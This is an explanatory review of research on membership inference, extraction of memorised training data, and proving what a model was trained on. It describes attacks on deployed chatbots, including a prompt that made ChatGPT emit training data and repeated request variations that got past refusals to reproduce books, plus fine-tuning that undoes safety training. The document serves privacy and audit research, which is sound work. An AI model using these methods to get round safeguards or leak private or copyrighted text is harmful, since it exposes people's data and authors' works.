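An attacker who cannot train reference models would probably do worse than this. Each reference model takes about as much compute to train as the target. For a target at the European threshold of 10^25 operations, training 128 reference models would take about 1.3 × 10^27 operations, nearly 13 times the threshold in President Biden's executive order. Hayes and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on what attacks that use less compute could achieve in the same setting. That bound is based on one very strong attack, and a better attack could still exceed it.

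It is also uncertain how far the results extend to much larger models. When Hayes and colleagues held the amount of data fixed, larger models leaked more. Frontier models are far larger than any in this experiment, but they also train on far more text, which tends to reduce leakage.

### Fine-tuned models are much easier to attack

A hospital might fine-tune a general language model on a few thousand of its own clinical notes. The fine-tuned model is a much better target for membership inference, partly because the data set is small and partly because the original model is often public. An attacker can use the original as a ready-made reference model that differs from the target only in the fine-tuning.

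Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, improved on the usual way of comparing the two models. Older attacks average the reduction in loss over a whole passage. That average can depend heavily on a few tokens, such as technical terms that occur throughout the fine-tuning data, which become much easier to predict in members and non-members alike. The newer attack slides a short window along the passage and counts how often the fine-tuned model does better than the original. Here is a simplified example with windows of two tokens:

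| Passage | Reduction in loss on six tokens in a row | Average | Windows where fine-tuning helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member | 0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.15 | 5 of 5 |
| Non-member | −0.1, −0.2, 3.0, −0.1, −0.2, −0.1 | 0.38 | 2 of 5 |

One token makes the average point to the wrong passage, but the count indicates the correct one because it gives every reduction the same weight, however large. Over eleven data sets, the window-based attack had an average AUC of 0.839, compared with 0.754 for the best older attack. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it identified 14.6% of members, up from 5.2%.

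In *What Hard Tokens Reveal*, Jawad, Xiao and Wu (2026) looked only at the tokens to which the fine-tuned model gave the lowest probabilities, and counted how many of them the original model had found even less likely. They tested this on two sets of clinical notes, the second of them synthetic. "Members found" is the share at a false-positive rate of 1%:

| Data and model | Loss attack: AUC | Loss attack: members found | Hard-token attack: AUC | Hard-token attack: members found |
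|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes, LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.821 | 31.5% | 0.866 | 42.5% |
| Clinical notes, Qwen-3-0.6B | 0.810 | 26.4% | 0.884 | 38.4% |
| Clinical notes, GPT-2 | 0.624 | 2.2% | 0.698 | 5.2% |
| Synthetic notes, LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.633 | 2.3% | 0.735 | 8.2% |
| Synthetic notes, Qwen-3-0.6B | 0.632 | 2.2% | 0.731 | 4.8% |
| Synthetic notes, GPT-2 | 0.535 | 1.3% | 0.568 | 1.8% |

The choice of data mattered more than the choice of attack. On the first set of notes, even the simple loss attack identified nearly a third of LLaMA's training records. Jawad, Xiao and Wu fine-tuned for only one pass, so records in a small enough data set can be exposed without repetition.

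The date flaw does not seem to explain these results. Jawad and colleagues split each data set in half, fine-tuned on one half and used the other as non-members. In their detailed analysis of synthetic school lessons, Chen, Du and colleagues also took non-members from held-out lessons of the same kind. A fine-tuning result from Hallinan and colleagues is less convincing. They reported AUCs of up to 0.92 on Tülu, a family of models fine-tuned to follow instructions, but their non-members came from different instruction data sets, so the attacks may have been detecting the source of the text rather than membership.

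Both new attacks need the model's probability for every token in the record, which many commercial APIs don't provide. The hard-token attack also needs a reference model with the same tokenizer, and performs near chance without one. Differentially private training also stopped the hard-token attack. With ε = 100, which provides almost no formal privacy guarantee, the AUC for Qwen on the first set of notes fell from 0.884 to 0.500.

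An attacker can sometimes infer membership without seeing the model's output probabilities. In *Pop Quiz Attack* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 turns each record into four multiple-choice questions, and the attacker guesses that the record is a member if the target model answers at least two correctly. The AUC averaged 0.873 across six models and was 0.950 for GPT-4o. The researchers had fine-tuned the models themselves on half of each of four data sets, all newer than the models' original training data, so the date flaw does not apply.

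This method probably would not work on pre-training data. A quiz tests whether a model can recall a fact, and the facts in these records were new to the models. A model trained on much of the web could have learned a television programme's rating from many pages, so a correct answer would not show which page was the source.

### Whole data sets and tokenizers

A newspaper or a website usually wants to know whether a developer used its archive, and doesn't need an answer for each page. That is an easier question, because weak evidence from many documents adds up. Suppose an attack has an AUC of only 0.55 on single documents, and the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width. The centres of the two curves are then about 0.18 standard deviations apart. If the attacker averages the scores of n unrelated documents, the gap between the centres grows to

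0.18 × √n

standard deviations of the average. With 100 documents it is 1.8, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.90. With 400 documents the AUC is above 0.99.

But bias adds up in the same way. If the archive is slightly older than the comparison documents, or differs slightly in style, averaging will turn that small difference into an apparently decisive result. A sound test needs documents that match the archive and that the developer certainly didn't use, such as unpublished drafts from the same writers. Tong and colleagues warn that tests of whole-data-set attacks on language models often have mismatched groups and wrong labels.

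They avoided both problems by instead attacking the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens before the model processes it. To build a tokenizer, a developer starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches the desired size. Strings that are common on just one website can become tokens. For instance, OpenAI's vocabulary contains "davidjl", part of a Reddit user's name.

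Many companies publish their tokenizers so that customers can check their bills, so an attacker doesn't have to query the model. Tokenizers are also quick to train. Tong and colleagues built 96 reference tokenizers in a little over two hours, some trained on a given website's pages and some not. They identified the tokens that appeared only when the website was included, then checked how many of these were in the target tokenizer's vocabulary.

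They tested the attack on 4,133 websites, half of which they had used to train the target tokenizer. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, about the size of OpenAI's latest at the time, the AUC was 0.771, and the attack found 34.6% of the members at a false-positive rate of 1%. For websites with 800 to 1,200 pages, those figures rose to 0.882 and 62.5%. A blind baseline scored 0.513 on the same websites, so the two groups were well matched.

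This is the best sound result on pre-training data, but it concerns the tokenizer's training data, which may differ from the model's. Some developers reuse another company's tokenizer, as the makers of ChatGLM did with OpenAI's. Tong and colleagues also had to test tokenizers they had trained themselves, because no company has disclosed exactly what its tokenizer was trained on.

The table lists the best result in each setting that does not depend on the date flaw.

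| Setting | What the attacker needs | Best sound result | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data, no new reference models | Token probabilities and an existing reference model | AUC of 0.62 on mixed text, 0.72 on code | Tests cover models of up to 12 billion weights |
| Pre-training data, with LiRA, after one pass over the usual amount of data | Probabilities, 128 reference models and similar data | AUC of 0.70 | Tests stop at 1 billion weights; the AUC can be higher with less data or more passes |
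| Pre-training data, text only | Text answers | AUC of 0.54 | True members of commercial models' training data are unknown |
| Fine-tuning data, with probabilities | Token probabilities and usually the original model | Average AUC of 0.84; up to 42.5% of clinical notes found at a 1% false-positive rate | Success varies greatly between data sets |
| Fine-tuning data, text only | Text answers | Average AUC of 0.87 | Works on facts that were new to the model |
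| Whole websites, through the tokenizer | The published tokenizer and similar web data | AUC of 0.77, or 0.88 for the largest sites | Untested on commercial tokenizers, whose data may differ from the model's |

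## How much training data can be extracted from deployed models, and do ordinary tests detect it?

Researchers have extracted poems, nearly complete novels and people's contact details from widely used models, including one that seemed to leak almost nothing in ordinary use. The leakage argument depends on whether testers could have found these leaks and whether developers could have fixed them without changing the training data.

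### Two ways to measure memorisation

Researchers look for memorised passages in a model's output because nobody can read them directly from its weights. In a continuation test, they give the model the start of a passage from its training data, usually 50 tokens, and check whether it produces the next 50 exactly. In a recovery test, they start without the training text, as an outside attacker would, and have the model generate a large amount of text. They then look for passages copied from the training data. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) calls text found by the first test "discoverable" and text found by the second "extractable".

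Both tests need long matches, because a model can produce a common phrase without having memorised any particular source. The usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested this on OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose training data is public. They used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 similar ones from after the training cutoff. When the model had to produce only 10 tokens, it completed 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the newer ones, which it could not have memorised. Requiring 50 tokens reduced this to 0.74% of the training passages and one of the newer ones.

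In the first well-known recovery test, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues prompted GPT-2 with snippets of web text and searched for its output on Google by hand. They confirmed about 600 memorised passages, roughly 0.00001% of the training data, whereas continuation tests on other models later found that about 1% was memorised. Nasr and colleagues found that most of this gap arose because the attack had worked much better than anyone could confirm by hand. They ran the attack on open models with public training data, had each model generate a billion tokens, and searched the training data for matches automatically. Each model yielded between several hundred thousand and several million different 50-token sequences.

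### What makes memorisation more likely?

Models are more likely to memorise passages that appear many times in their training data. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences.

Larger models generally memorise more. When Nasr and colleagues generated text with Meta's LLaMA models, memorised sequences made up 0.79% of the output from the version with 65 billion weights and 0.29% from the one with 7 billion. Models trained for longer also leaked more.

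Longer prompts can reveal more of the text a model has already memorised. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. For a novel published after the model was trained, longer prompts revealed only the copyright notice.

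### ChatGPT under ordinary prompts and under attack

Nasr and colleagues also tested gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. They first adapted the prompts that had worked on other models and generated 50 million tokens. Only 0.02% of these tokens belonged to a 50-token sequence they could find on the web. This rate was lower than for any other model in the study, including one with just 1.3 billion weights.

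The low rate was misleading because developers train chatbots to reply to users rather than continue whatever text they receive. Nasr and colleagues found an unusual request that eventually made ChatGPT drop its conversational style. Much of what it then wrote was nonsense, but some was training data copied word for word. The researchers put the rate at 150 times that of the ordinary prompts, or about 3% of the output.

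"Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models" reports recovering more than 10,000 different passages of training data from ChatGPT for $200 in queries, and estimates that a larger budget would yield over ten times as many. The longest passage was more than 4,000 characters long. The passages included personal information about dozens of people, paragraphs from novels, whole poems and a bitcoin address.

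OpenAI had not published its training data, so the researchers compared ChatGPT's output with nine terabytes of text from four public collections that other developers use for training. To make coincidences unlikely, they counted only matches of at least 50 tokens. They had found that recent news articles, apart from direct quotations, shared no run longer than 25 tokens with older training data. The method misses any training data outside the four collections, so the count of 10,000 is a minimum.

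As far as the researchers knew, the attack worked only on ChatGPT, and they gave OpenAI 90 days' notice before publishing. Simple prompts had already produced a warning sign. Under them, a related OpenAI model that continued text instead of chatting leaked training data at about 40 times ChatGPT's apparent rate.

### Whole books in open models

A standard continuation test gives a yes or a no, but chatbots usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different text. In their study of books, Cooper and colleagues therefore calculated the probability that a model would produce the next 50 tokens exactly:

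p = p1 × p2 × … × p50,

where p1 is the probability of the first correct token, p2 that of the second after the first, and so on. Even if a model gives every correct token a probability of 90%, p is only 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. They counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, which means about one success in a thousand attempts. They did not have to make those attempts, because a single pass through the model gives all 50 probabilities.

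They applied this to overlapping passages from 200 books, using 14 models with public weights. For two novels, the table gives the share of the text that lies in passages with p of at least 1%. Meta trained its Llama models on Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that includes both novels, and Pythia's developers also used it.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
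|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

Most models had memorised very little of most books. Even Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, but it had memorised nearly all of *Harry Potter* and George Orwell's *1984*. A developer could truthfully report the average without revealing that the model contained nearly complete novels, so checking for leaks of particular works requires testing those works.

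These passages are short, and extracting them one at a time requires already having half the book. But Cooper and colleagues also gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of *Harry Potter* and let it continue from its own output, supplying only the chapter headings after that. The model reproduced the whole book almost exactly, scoring 0.992 on a similarity measure where 1 is an exact match.

### Books from commercial chatbots

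Commercial chatbots have safeguards that a downloaded model lacks. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers tried many variations of the request until one worked. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly.

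| Model | Share of *Harry Potter* recovered | Variations tried before one worked | Cost of the continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | None needed | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | None needed | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 | $1.37 |

Claude also reproduced nearly all of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. But the researchers mostly tested books they expected the models to have memorised heavily, and most attempts still recovered 10% or less. None of the models got past the opening of *The Duchess War*, a novel from 2012. They also failed on a control novel from July 2025, which was too recent to be in their training data.

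The settings differed between models, so the table does not show which one had memorised the most. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter because it refused to continue, which does not necessarily mean it had memorised no more. When Ahmed and colleagues restarted it at the beginning of each chapter and repeated requests it had refused, they recovered more text. They call their results a "loose lower bound" on what the models had memorised.

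### Recall restored by fine-tuning

Many companies let customers fine-tune a model through its API, which can undo some of its safety training. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages. They then gave the models summaries of passages from 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never copied more than 26 words in a row. Afterwards, the longest copied run from any of the models was over 460 words. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's books reproduced text by more than 30 other authors, which the models must have memorised before fine-tuning.

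Liu and colleagues also reported that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, but this figure is much less reliable. It counts every word in a match of at least five words, pooled over 100 attempts at every passage. Cooper (2026), who also worked on both studies of book extraction, calls the measurement invalid in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. Cooper points out that five-word matches can easily be coincidences and that the summaries supply many of the names and phrases a model would need. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the measure gave coverage of 20–51% even though no single answer had copied more than 20 words in a row from the passage it was meant to reproduce.

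Liu and colleagues estimated the coverage expected by chance by comparing a book with text that the models had written from summaries of an unrelated book. It averaged 11%, far below the 49% they found after fine-tuning on a different author. This baseline accounts for common phrases but not for words supplied by a book's own summary, because the summaries described a different book. Cooper would prefer a control that runs the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained.

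Long matches avoid both problems, and Cooper accepts them as genuine extraction. In the tests that used a different author for fine-tuning, only 5.6% of the covered words were in matches of at least 50 words, or roughly 3% of the average book. For Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, though, GPT-4o's matches of that length covered 69% of the text. So fine-tuning can make a chatbot produce long passages that it would not otherwise output, but for most of these books nobody has shown that it recovers close to the whole text.

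Liu and colleagues also compared versions of Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta published from both before and after chat training. The version from before chat training copied up to 2,680 words in a row, and its coverage reached 92%. Coverage fell to 10–25% after chat training, then rose to 50–80% when the researchers fine-tuned the chat version on Murakami. These percentages have the same weakness as the others, but the pattern suggests that chat training mostly suppresses memorised text without removing it.

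A test of the original model would miss what its customers can extract after fine-tuning it. However, Cooper estimates that generating the text from GPT-4o alone cost at least $11,500, or about $140 per book, and anyone using this method to read a book would already need a copy to write the summaries and recognise the genuine passages.

### What does a clean test show?

If a model doesn't reproduce a passage in a test, it may not have memorised the passage, or the test may have used the wrong prompt or too few attempts. Suppose one attempt succeeds with probability p. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

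1 − (1 − p)^n,

so a tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing the passage needs about 3/p attempts. For p = 0.1%, that is 3,000.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues measured how much memorised text could not be extracted in any realistic number of attempts. They calculated the probability that Llama 3.1 70B assigns to every 50-token passage in *The Da Vinci Code* and in a newer book by the same author, which the model could not have trained on. They counted a passage as memorised if its probability was higher than that of any passage in the newer book, excluding older text that the newer book quotes. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book would appear word for word within 100,000 attempts at each passage. Some of the other memorised passages would take about 3 × 10^21 attempts.

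Text that takes that many attempts to extract is not leaking in practice, but a better prompt or some fine-tuning could later make the model much more likely to produce it.

A test that is too small can also rank models in the wrong order. Nasr and colleagues at first extracted more memorised text from a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights than from a GPT-Neo model with 6 billion. With many more queries, they began to find fewer new passages from Pythia, and the total from GPT-Neo became larger.

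Neither kind of test replaces the other. On GPT-Neo, a continuation test found 5,010 memorised sequences in a sample of the training data. Random prompting recovered only 36% of them, even after several hundred billion tokens of output, but it also recovered 618 sequences that the continuation test had missed.

Passing a membership inference test says even less about extraction. In their LiRA experiments, Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could detect that a passage was in the training data and how easily they could extract it. The two attacks measure different things. LiRA looks for a change in the loss, however high the loss remains, while extraction needs the loss to be very low. For a 50-token passage to have p of at least 0.1%, its average loss can be at most

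ln(1000) / 50 = 0.14 per token.

If training on a 50-token passage lowers its average loss from 2.6 to 2.5, LiRA might detect the difference, but the chance of the model reproducing the passage is e^(−125), or about 5 × 10^(−55). Conversely, a famous quotation is easy to extract, but it can be hard to detect whether a particular web page containing it was in the training data, because the model would reproduce the quotation with or without that page.

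### Would better tests find the leaks?

Regulators could respond to the leakage argument by adding extraction attacks to their tests, and this would work well for the books. Gemini and Grok reproduced *Harry Potter* on request, so even a simple test would have caught them. A tester with access to a model's probabilities can measure how likely a continuation is without making thousands of attempts, and so find text that a customer would almost never see. If the provider lets customers fine-tune a model, testers can also fine-tune it before testing, as Liu and colleagues did.

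The reply works less well for ChatGPT. Testers can now include the 2023 attack, but Nasr and colleagues had not found it before July of that year. A regulator relying on the best tests available then would probably have seen the 0.02% rate and been reassured. Testing a version of the model without chat training would have given a better estimate, because it does not depend on guessing which prompt will get around that training. An outsider can do this only if the developer provides such a version.

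Leaks of private text are even harder to detect. A tester needs only a copy of the book to check for *Harry Potter*, but if a model produces a stranger's medical history, an outsider may be unable to tell whether it is real. Nasr and colleagues could confirm only text that also appeared in their public collections. The developer could search its own training data for a match, as the researchers did with open models. Because a thorough test for leaks needs the training data as well as the model, regulators could require developers to run this search, or give independent testers access to the data.

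### What filters and deduplication miss

Once a tester has found a leak, the provider's quickest remedy is an output filter, which blocks answers that match protected text. In several of the experiments by Liu and colleagues, Gemini's filter returned an empty answer with a notice naming the matched book. The filter also interrupted early runs by Ahmed and colleagues, but they found settings that let them recover three-quarters of *Harry Potter*.

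A filter like this needs something to compare the output with. Google can list famous novels, but listing every private phone number in the training data would be much harder. A filter that looks for exact copies also misses close paraphrases. GPT-4.1 retold scenes from *A Game of Thrones* with the same characters and events but in different words, and Ahmed and colleagues' measure counted none of this as extraction.

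Deduplication, which removes repeated text before training, tackles one cause of memorisation. Cooper and colleagues list it among the training choices that significantly affect how much a model memorises. But a direct comparison by Nasr and colleagues found no benefit. They generated a billion tokens from each of four Pythia models, two of which had trained on deduplicated data:

| Pythia model | Share of output that was memorised | Different 50-token sequences recovered |
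|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion weights | 0.453% | 811,384 |
| 1.4 billion weights, deduplicated | 0.578% | 837,582 |
| 6.9 billion weights | 0.548% | 1,281,172 |
| 6.9 billion weights, deduplicated | 0.596% | 1,313,758 |

One possible reason is that copies often differ slightly. Liu and colleagues searched two large collections of web text for the long passages that their models had reproduced. About 90% of the passages over 150 words had no exact match, but only 13% had no match when the researchers ignored capitalization and punctuation. A program that removes only exact duplicates would keep many such copies.

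Training with differential privacy limits memorisation more reliably, though it makes the model less capable. The other option is to leave the text out of the training data. Microsoft did not train Phi 4 on whole copyrighted books. When Cooper and colleagues tested it on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, they could extract only four short passages, all well-known quotations that also appear on many web pages, such as verses from the King James Bible. Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta had trained on the book, reproduced much of Coates's own writing. The two models differ in other ways too, so the training data may not explain the whole gap.

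## Can an outsider establish from a model what it was trained on?

An outsider can sometimes prove that a developer trained a model on a particular text, but only if the text's owner prepared it for such a test before publishing it or the model recites long passages of it. Proving that a record was absent from the training data is much harder, and nobody can do it from the weights alone. This supports the verification argument, because an inspector checking whether a developer obeyed a rule about data needs the developer's own records.

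### What an accuser has to show

Suppose a newspaper claims in court that a developer trained a model on one of its articles, and offers as evidence the model's unusually low loss on that article. The court needs to know how often a model not trained on the article would have a loss that low. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody can answer this for a commercial model. To measure the false-positive rate, the newspaper would have to train many models on the same data without the article and count how often the loss was that low. It doesn't have the data or the training procedure, and it could not afford to train even one such model.

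Researchers usually run the attack instead on other articles, published after training, that the developer cannot have used. Newer articles are harder to predict for reasons unrelated to membership. Zhang and colleagues point out that even if the articles matched perfectly, the newspaper would only have measured many articles on one model, while the court is asking about one article across all the models the developer might have trained.

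The false-positive rate measured on other unused articles can differ greatly from the rate on the disputed article. Suppose that models not trained on the disputed article have a loss of 0 on it half the time, by luck, and a loss of 1 otherwise, while their loss on every other unused article is always 1. An accuser who treats any loss below 0.5 as proof of training will wrongly accuse half of all innocent developers, but would measure a false-positive rate of zero on the other articles.

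Another proposal is to compare articles from just before the model's training cutoff with articles from just after it, so that the two groups are nearly the same age. According to Zhang and colleagues, this helps only with text published close to the cutoff. The developer may have collected that newspaper's website a year before the cutoff, in which case none of the test articles would be members even if the developer had used the whole older archive. Some developers also add newer data after the official cutoff, so the supposed non-members may be members.

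Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, also found that attacks often flag records that were not in the training data but closely resemble ones that were. They describe a trial in which an auditor accuses a developer of using sensitive data, and the developer discredits the auditor by showing how often the attack flags similar records that the developer never used. If many outlets covered the same event in similar words, a positive result may not show whose article the developer used.

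### Comparing a work with its own drafts

Dataset inference, which tests a whole collection of documents at once, needs a comparable set that the developer cannot have trained on. Maini and colleagues suggested using an author's unpublished drafts.

Zhang and colleagues object that a final version is usually more polished than its drafts, so a model might predict it more easily even without having trained on it. Their more serious objection is that publishing a text changes the rest of the web.

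They illustrate this with a thought experiment. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list, and "Leo Osborne" had been as likely as "Harry Potter". A developer collects text from the web, removes every excerpt from the books, and trains a model on what is left. The model will still predict the books' text better with the name "Harry Potter" than with "Leo Osborne", because it was trained on encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan sites about Harry Potter. The test would therefore wrongly indicate that the developer had trained on the books. A fair comparison would need a model trained on a web where everyone had written about Leo Osborne instead.

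This second objection is much weaker for a document that nobody quotes or discusses. The difference in polish remains, though, and it adds up over many documents.

### Random markers

The comparison becomes sound if chance decides which text gets published. Zhang and colleagues describe a test that works like this:

1. Before publishing a page, the publisher draws one marker at random from a list of, say, 1,000 meaningless strings.
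2. It hides the marker in the page's code, where a program collecting web pages will find it but a human reader will not. It never publishes the other 999.
3. Once the model is available, the publisher measures its loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them from lowest to highest.

If the developer did not train on the marker, nothing distinguishes it from the other strings, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. More generally, for a list of N strings, the chance that the published one is among the top k is

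false-positive rate ≤ k / N.

Nobody has to retrain the model, because the randomness comes from the publisher's draw, not from training. The draw also makes false positives unlikely. If a model happens to have a very low loss on one of the strings, the publisher probably drew a different one.

The bound holds if the draw is uniform and independent of the training, and if the marker does not influence anything else the developer might collect. A random string that nobody reads or quotes should satisfy the second condition. A court would also want evidence that the publisher drew the marker when it says it did, and did not choose it afterwards to fit the result. Depositing the full list and the chosen marker with a third party before publication would provide that evidence.

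If 1,000 publishers run a test with a 1 in 1,000 error rate on a model that used none of their pages, on average one will see its marker rank first. A longer list of possible markers lowers the error rate, and Zhang and colleagues give the example of a nine-digit number, which has a billion possible values. A publisher can estimate the rank from a random sample of the alternatives, but a sample of about 1,000 cannot bring the error rate much below 1 in 1,000.

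A publisher can also combine many weak results. Suppose it puts a separate marker on each of 100 pages. If the developer used none of them, the average rank should be close to the middle of the list, with a standard deviation of about

28.9% / √100 = 2.9 percentage points.

An average rank 40% of the way down the list would then be about 3.5 standard deviations better than expected, which would happen by chance about once in 3,700 tests. This result doesn't require any single marker to rank near the top. The random draw also rules out the hidden differences that can mislead dataset inference.

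The test can fail to detect that a publisher's pages were used. A model may learn very little from a string that appears only once in its training data, and a developer who cleans web pages before training may remove hidden text. The test also doesn't work for anything published before the marker was added, and it requires the model's probabilities for each string, which many commercial APIs do not provide.

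### Watermarks and recited passages

A watermark spreads the random signal through the text itself. The publisher uses a secret key to sort the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, then has a language model write the text with a slight preference for green ones. A model trained on enough of this text picks up some of the preference. Because the key is random, the publisher can calculate how many green tokens a model that was not trained on the text would produce by chance.

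Suppose a quarter of the vocabulary is green, and a suspected model chooses green tokens 26% of the time instead of 25%. If each token counts as a separate draw, then after n tokens the excess, measured in standard deviations, is

0.01 × √n / √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.023 × √n.

The test needs only about 47,000 tokens of output to reach five standard deviations, a result that would occur by chance less than one time in three million.

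It is difficult to get enough watermarked text into the training data. Zhang and colleagues cite work showing that the test can give high confidence when only 5% of the training text carries the watermark. But 5% of the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used for V3 would be 740 billion tokens, more than any newspaper could write. If the test needs close to that share, it is better suited to fine-tuning data. Publishers would also have to let a language model write or rewrite their text, which many authors would refuse.

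The remaining sound method needs no preparation. If a model recites a long, unpredictable passage, the accuser can argue that it would almost never have done so without training on the text. Zhang and colleagues express this roughly as

false-positive rate ≲ prompts tried / plausible outputs.

With ten plausible choices for each of 50 tokens, there are 10^50 possible passages, so a million prompts would give a false-positive rate of about 10^−44. This estimate assumes that every plausible output is equally likely, which is never quite true. After "1 2 3 4", there is really only one plausible continuation. Extracted text usually counts as evidence of training only if the passage is long and the prompt is short and reveals nothing about it, which keeps the number of plausible outputs large.

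A model's recitation of a passage shows that the developer trained on those words, but not where the developer got them. Most training text never comes out word for word, so this method gives most text owners no evidence.

Each of these methods can prove that a text was in the training data, but not that it was absent. If a marker ranks in the middle of the list or a model fails to recite a passage, the developer may have left the text out, or the model may have trained on it and learned little from it.

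### Why the weights cannot prove absence

A developer sometimes needs to prove that a model does not depend on a particular record. Under European privacy law, for instance, a person can ask a company to delete their data. Researchers have developed "unlearning" methods that try to remove a record's influence from a trained model. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue that nobody can confirm the removal by examining the weights, because training on different data can produce the same weights.

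Each training step averages the gradients of a small batch of records, which are the changes that each record would make to the weights:

new weights = old weights − η × average gradient of the batch,

where η is the step size. Only the average matters. In a model with a single weight, a batch of two records with gradients of 2 and 4 has the same effect as a batch with gradients of 1 and 5. If the forbidden record is in the first batch, the resulting weight does not reveal it.

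A real model has billions of weights, and all of them would have to match at once. Large batches make a close match more likely, because averages over many records vary less. If the gradients of individual records have a total variance of σ², the average over b records is at least a distance ε from the overall mean with a probability of at most

σ² / (b × ε²).

With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is 10% for a batch of 1,000 records and 0.1% for a batch of 100,000. So two large batches from the same source will usually move the weights to almost the same place, even if they share no records.

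Thudi and colleagues used this to forge a training history. They assumed that the developer logs the weights after each training step and the records used in it, and that a verifier checks the log by repeating steps. Different chips give slightly different results, so the verifier must accept a small error. To hide a record, a dishonest developer finds every step that used it. For each one, the developer assembles many random batches from the other records, picks the batch that leads closest to the saved weights, and writes it into the log, leaving the model unchanged.

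In a test on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the forged steps differed from the saved weights by about 0.000001 with batches of 1,000 records. With replacements drawn from only 1,000 records, a sixtieth of the data, the error stayed below 0.0001. In principle, a developer could therefore claim to have trained a model on a small approved data set when it had used a much larger one.

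Such a log could also serve as a defence in court. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) examines how a model's owner might rebut a claim that it trained the model on someone's record. A log that passes every check and does not contain the record would be strong evidence against the claim.

Thudi and colleagues present the digit experiment as an initial result and accept that a stricter verifier might catch their forgeries. Their main conclusion is that a developer can make auditable claims only about the procedure it followed, and that an outsider has to watch or check that procedure. Claims of differential privacy also concern the training procedure and have to be checked in the same way.

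### Can a verifier catch a forged history?

The forgery depends on the verifier accepting some error. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) reports an argument by Baluta and colleagues that a verifier should accept none. Computer arithmetic is deterministic, so repeating an honest training step on the same hardware and software should reproduce the saved weights exactly. Baluta and colleagues proved that the existing forging methods cannot produce an exact match.

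Suliman and colleagues agree that a zero-error check is possible when the verifier has the original hardware and software, but they consider it unrealistic in general. Computers round the result of each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and software may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. The researchers therefore measured these harmless errors in several kinds of network, including transformers, and found that forged steps often produced errors several orders of magnitude larger. A verifier who knows the usual size of the harmless errors could set the tolerance there and reject those forgeries.

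A cleverer forger might construct records instead of searching for them. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) gives a mathematical argument that a randomly chosen record is extremely unlikely to work as a forgery, but the argument does not cover deliberately constructed records. For simple networks, Suliman and colleagues reduced the problem of constructing a forged record to solving a set of linear equations. The equations may have infinitely many solutions, but most are not valid data. For example, a solution might require a pixel value of −40 in an image whose scale runs from 0 to 255. Suliman and colleagues suspect that finding a valid solution is computationally infeasible even for logistic regression, but they have not proved it.

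These results make forged histories a much smaller threat to a careful auditor than the original theorem suggests. They don't help an outsider who has only the weights, because without a log the outsider has no steps to repeat and the developer has no need to forge any. The outsider also doesn't know what the weights would have been without the disputed record, and the newspaper's case in court fails because it lacks the same comparison.

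### When the developer supplies its records

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, define a "proof of training data" as any procedure that convinces a verifier which data produced a given model. Their work builds on proof of learning, an earlier idea in which the developer hands over weights saved throughout training and the records used between saves, and the verifier repeats parts of the training.

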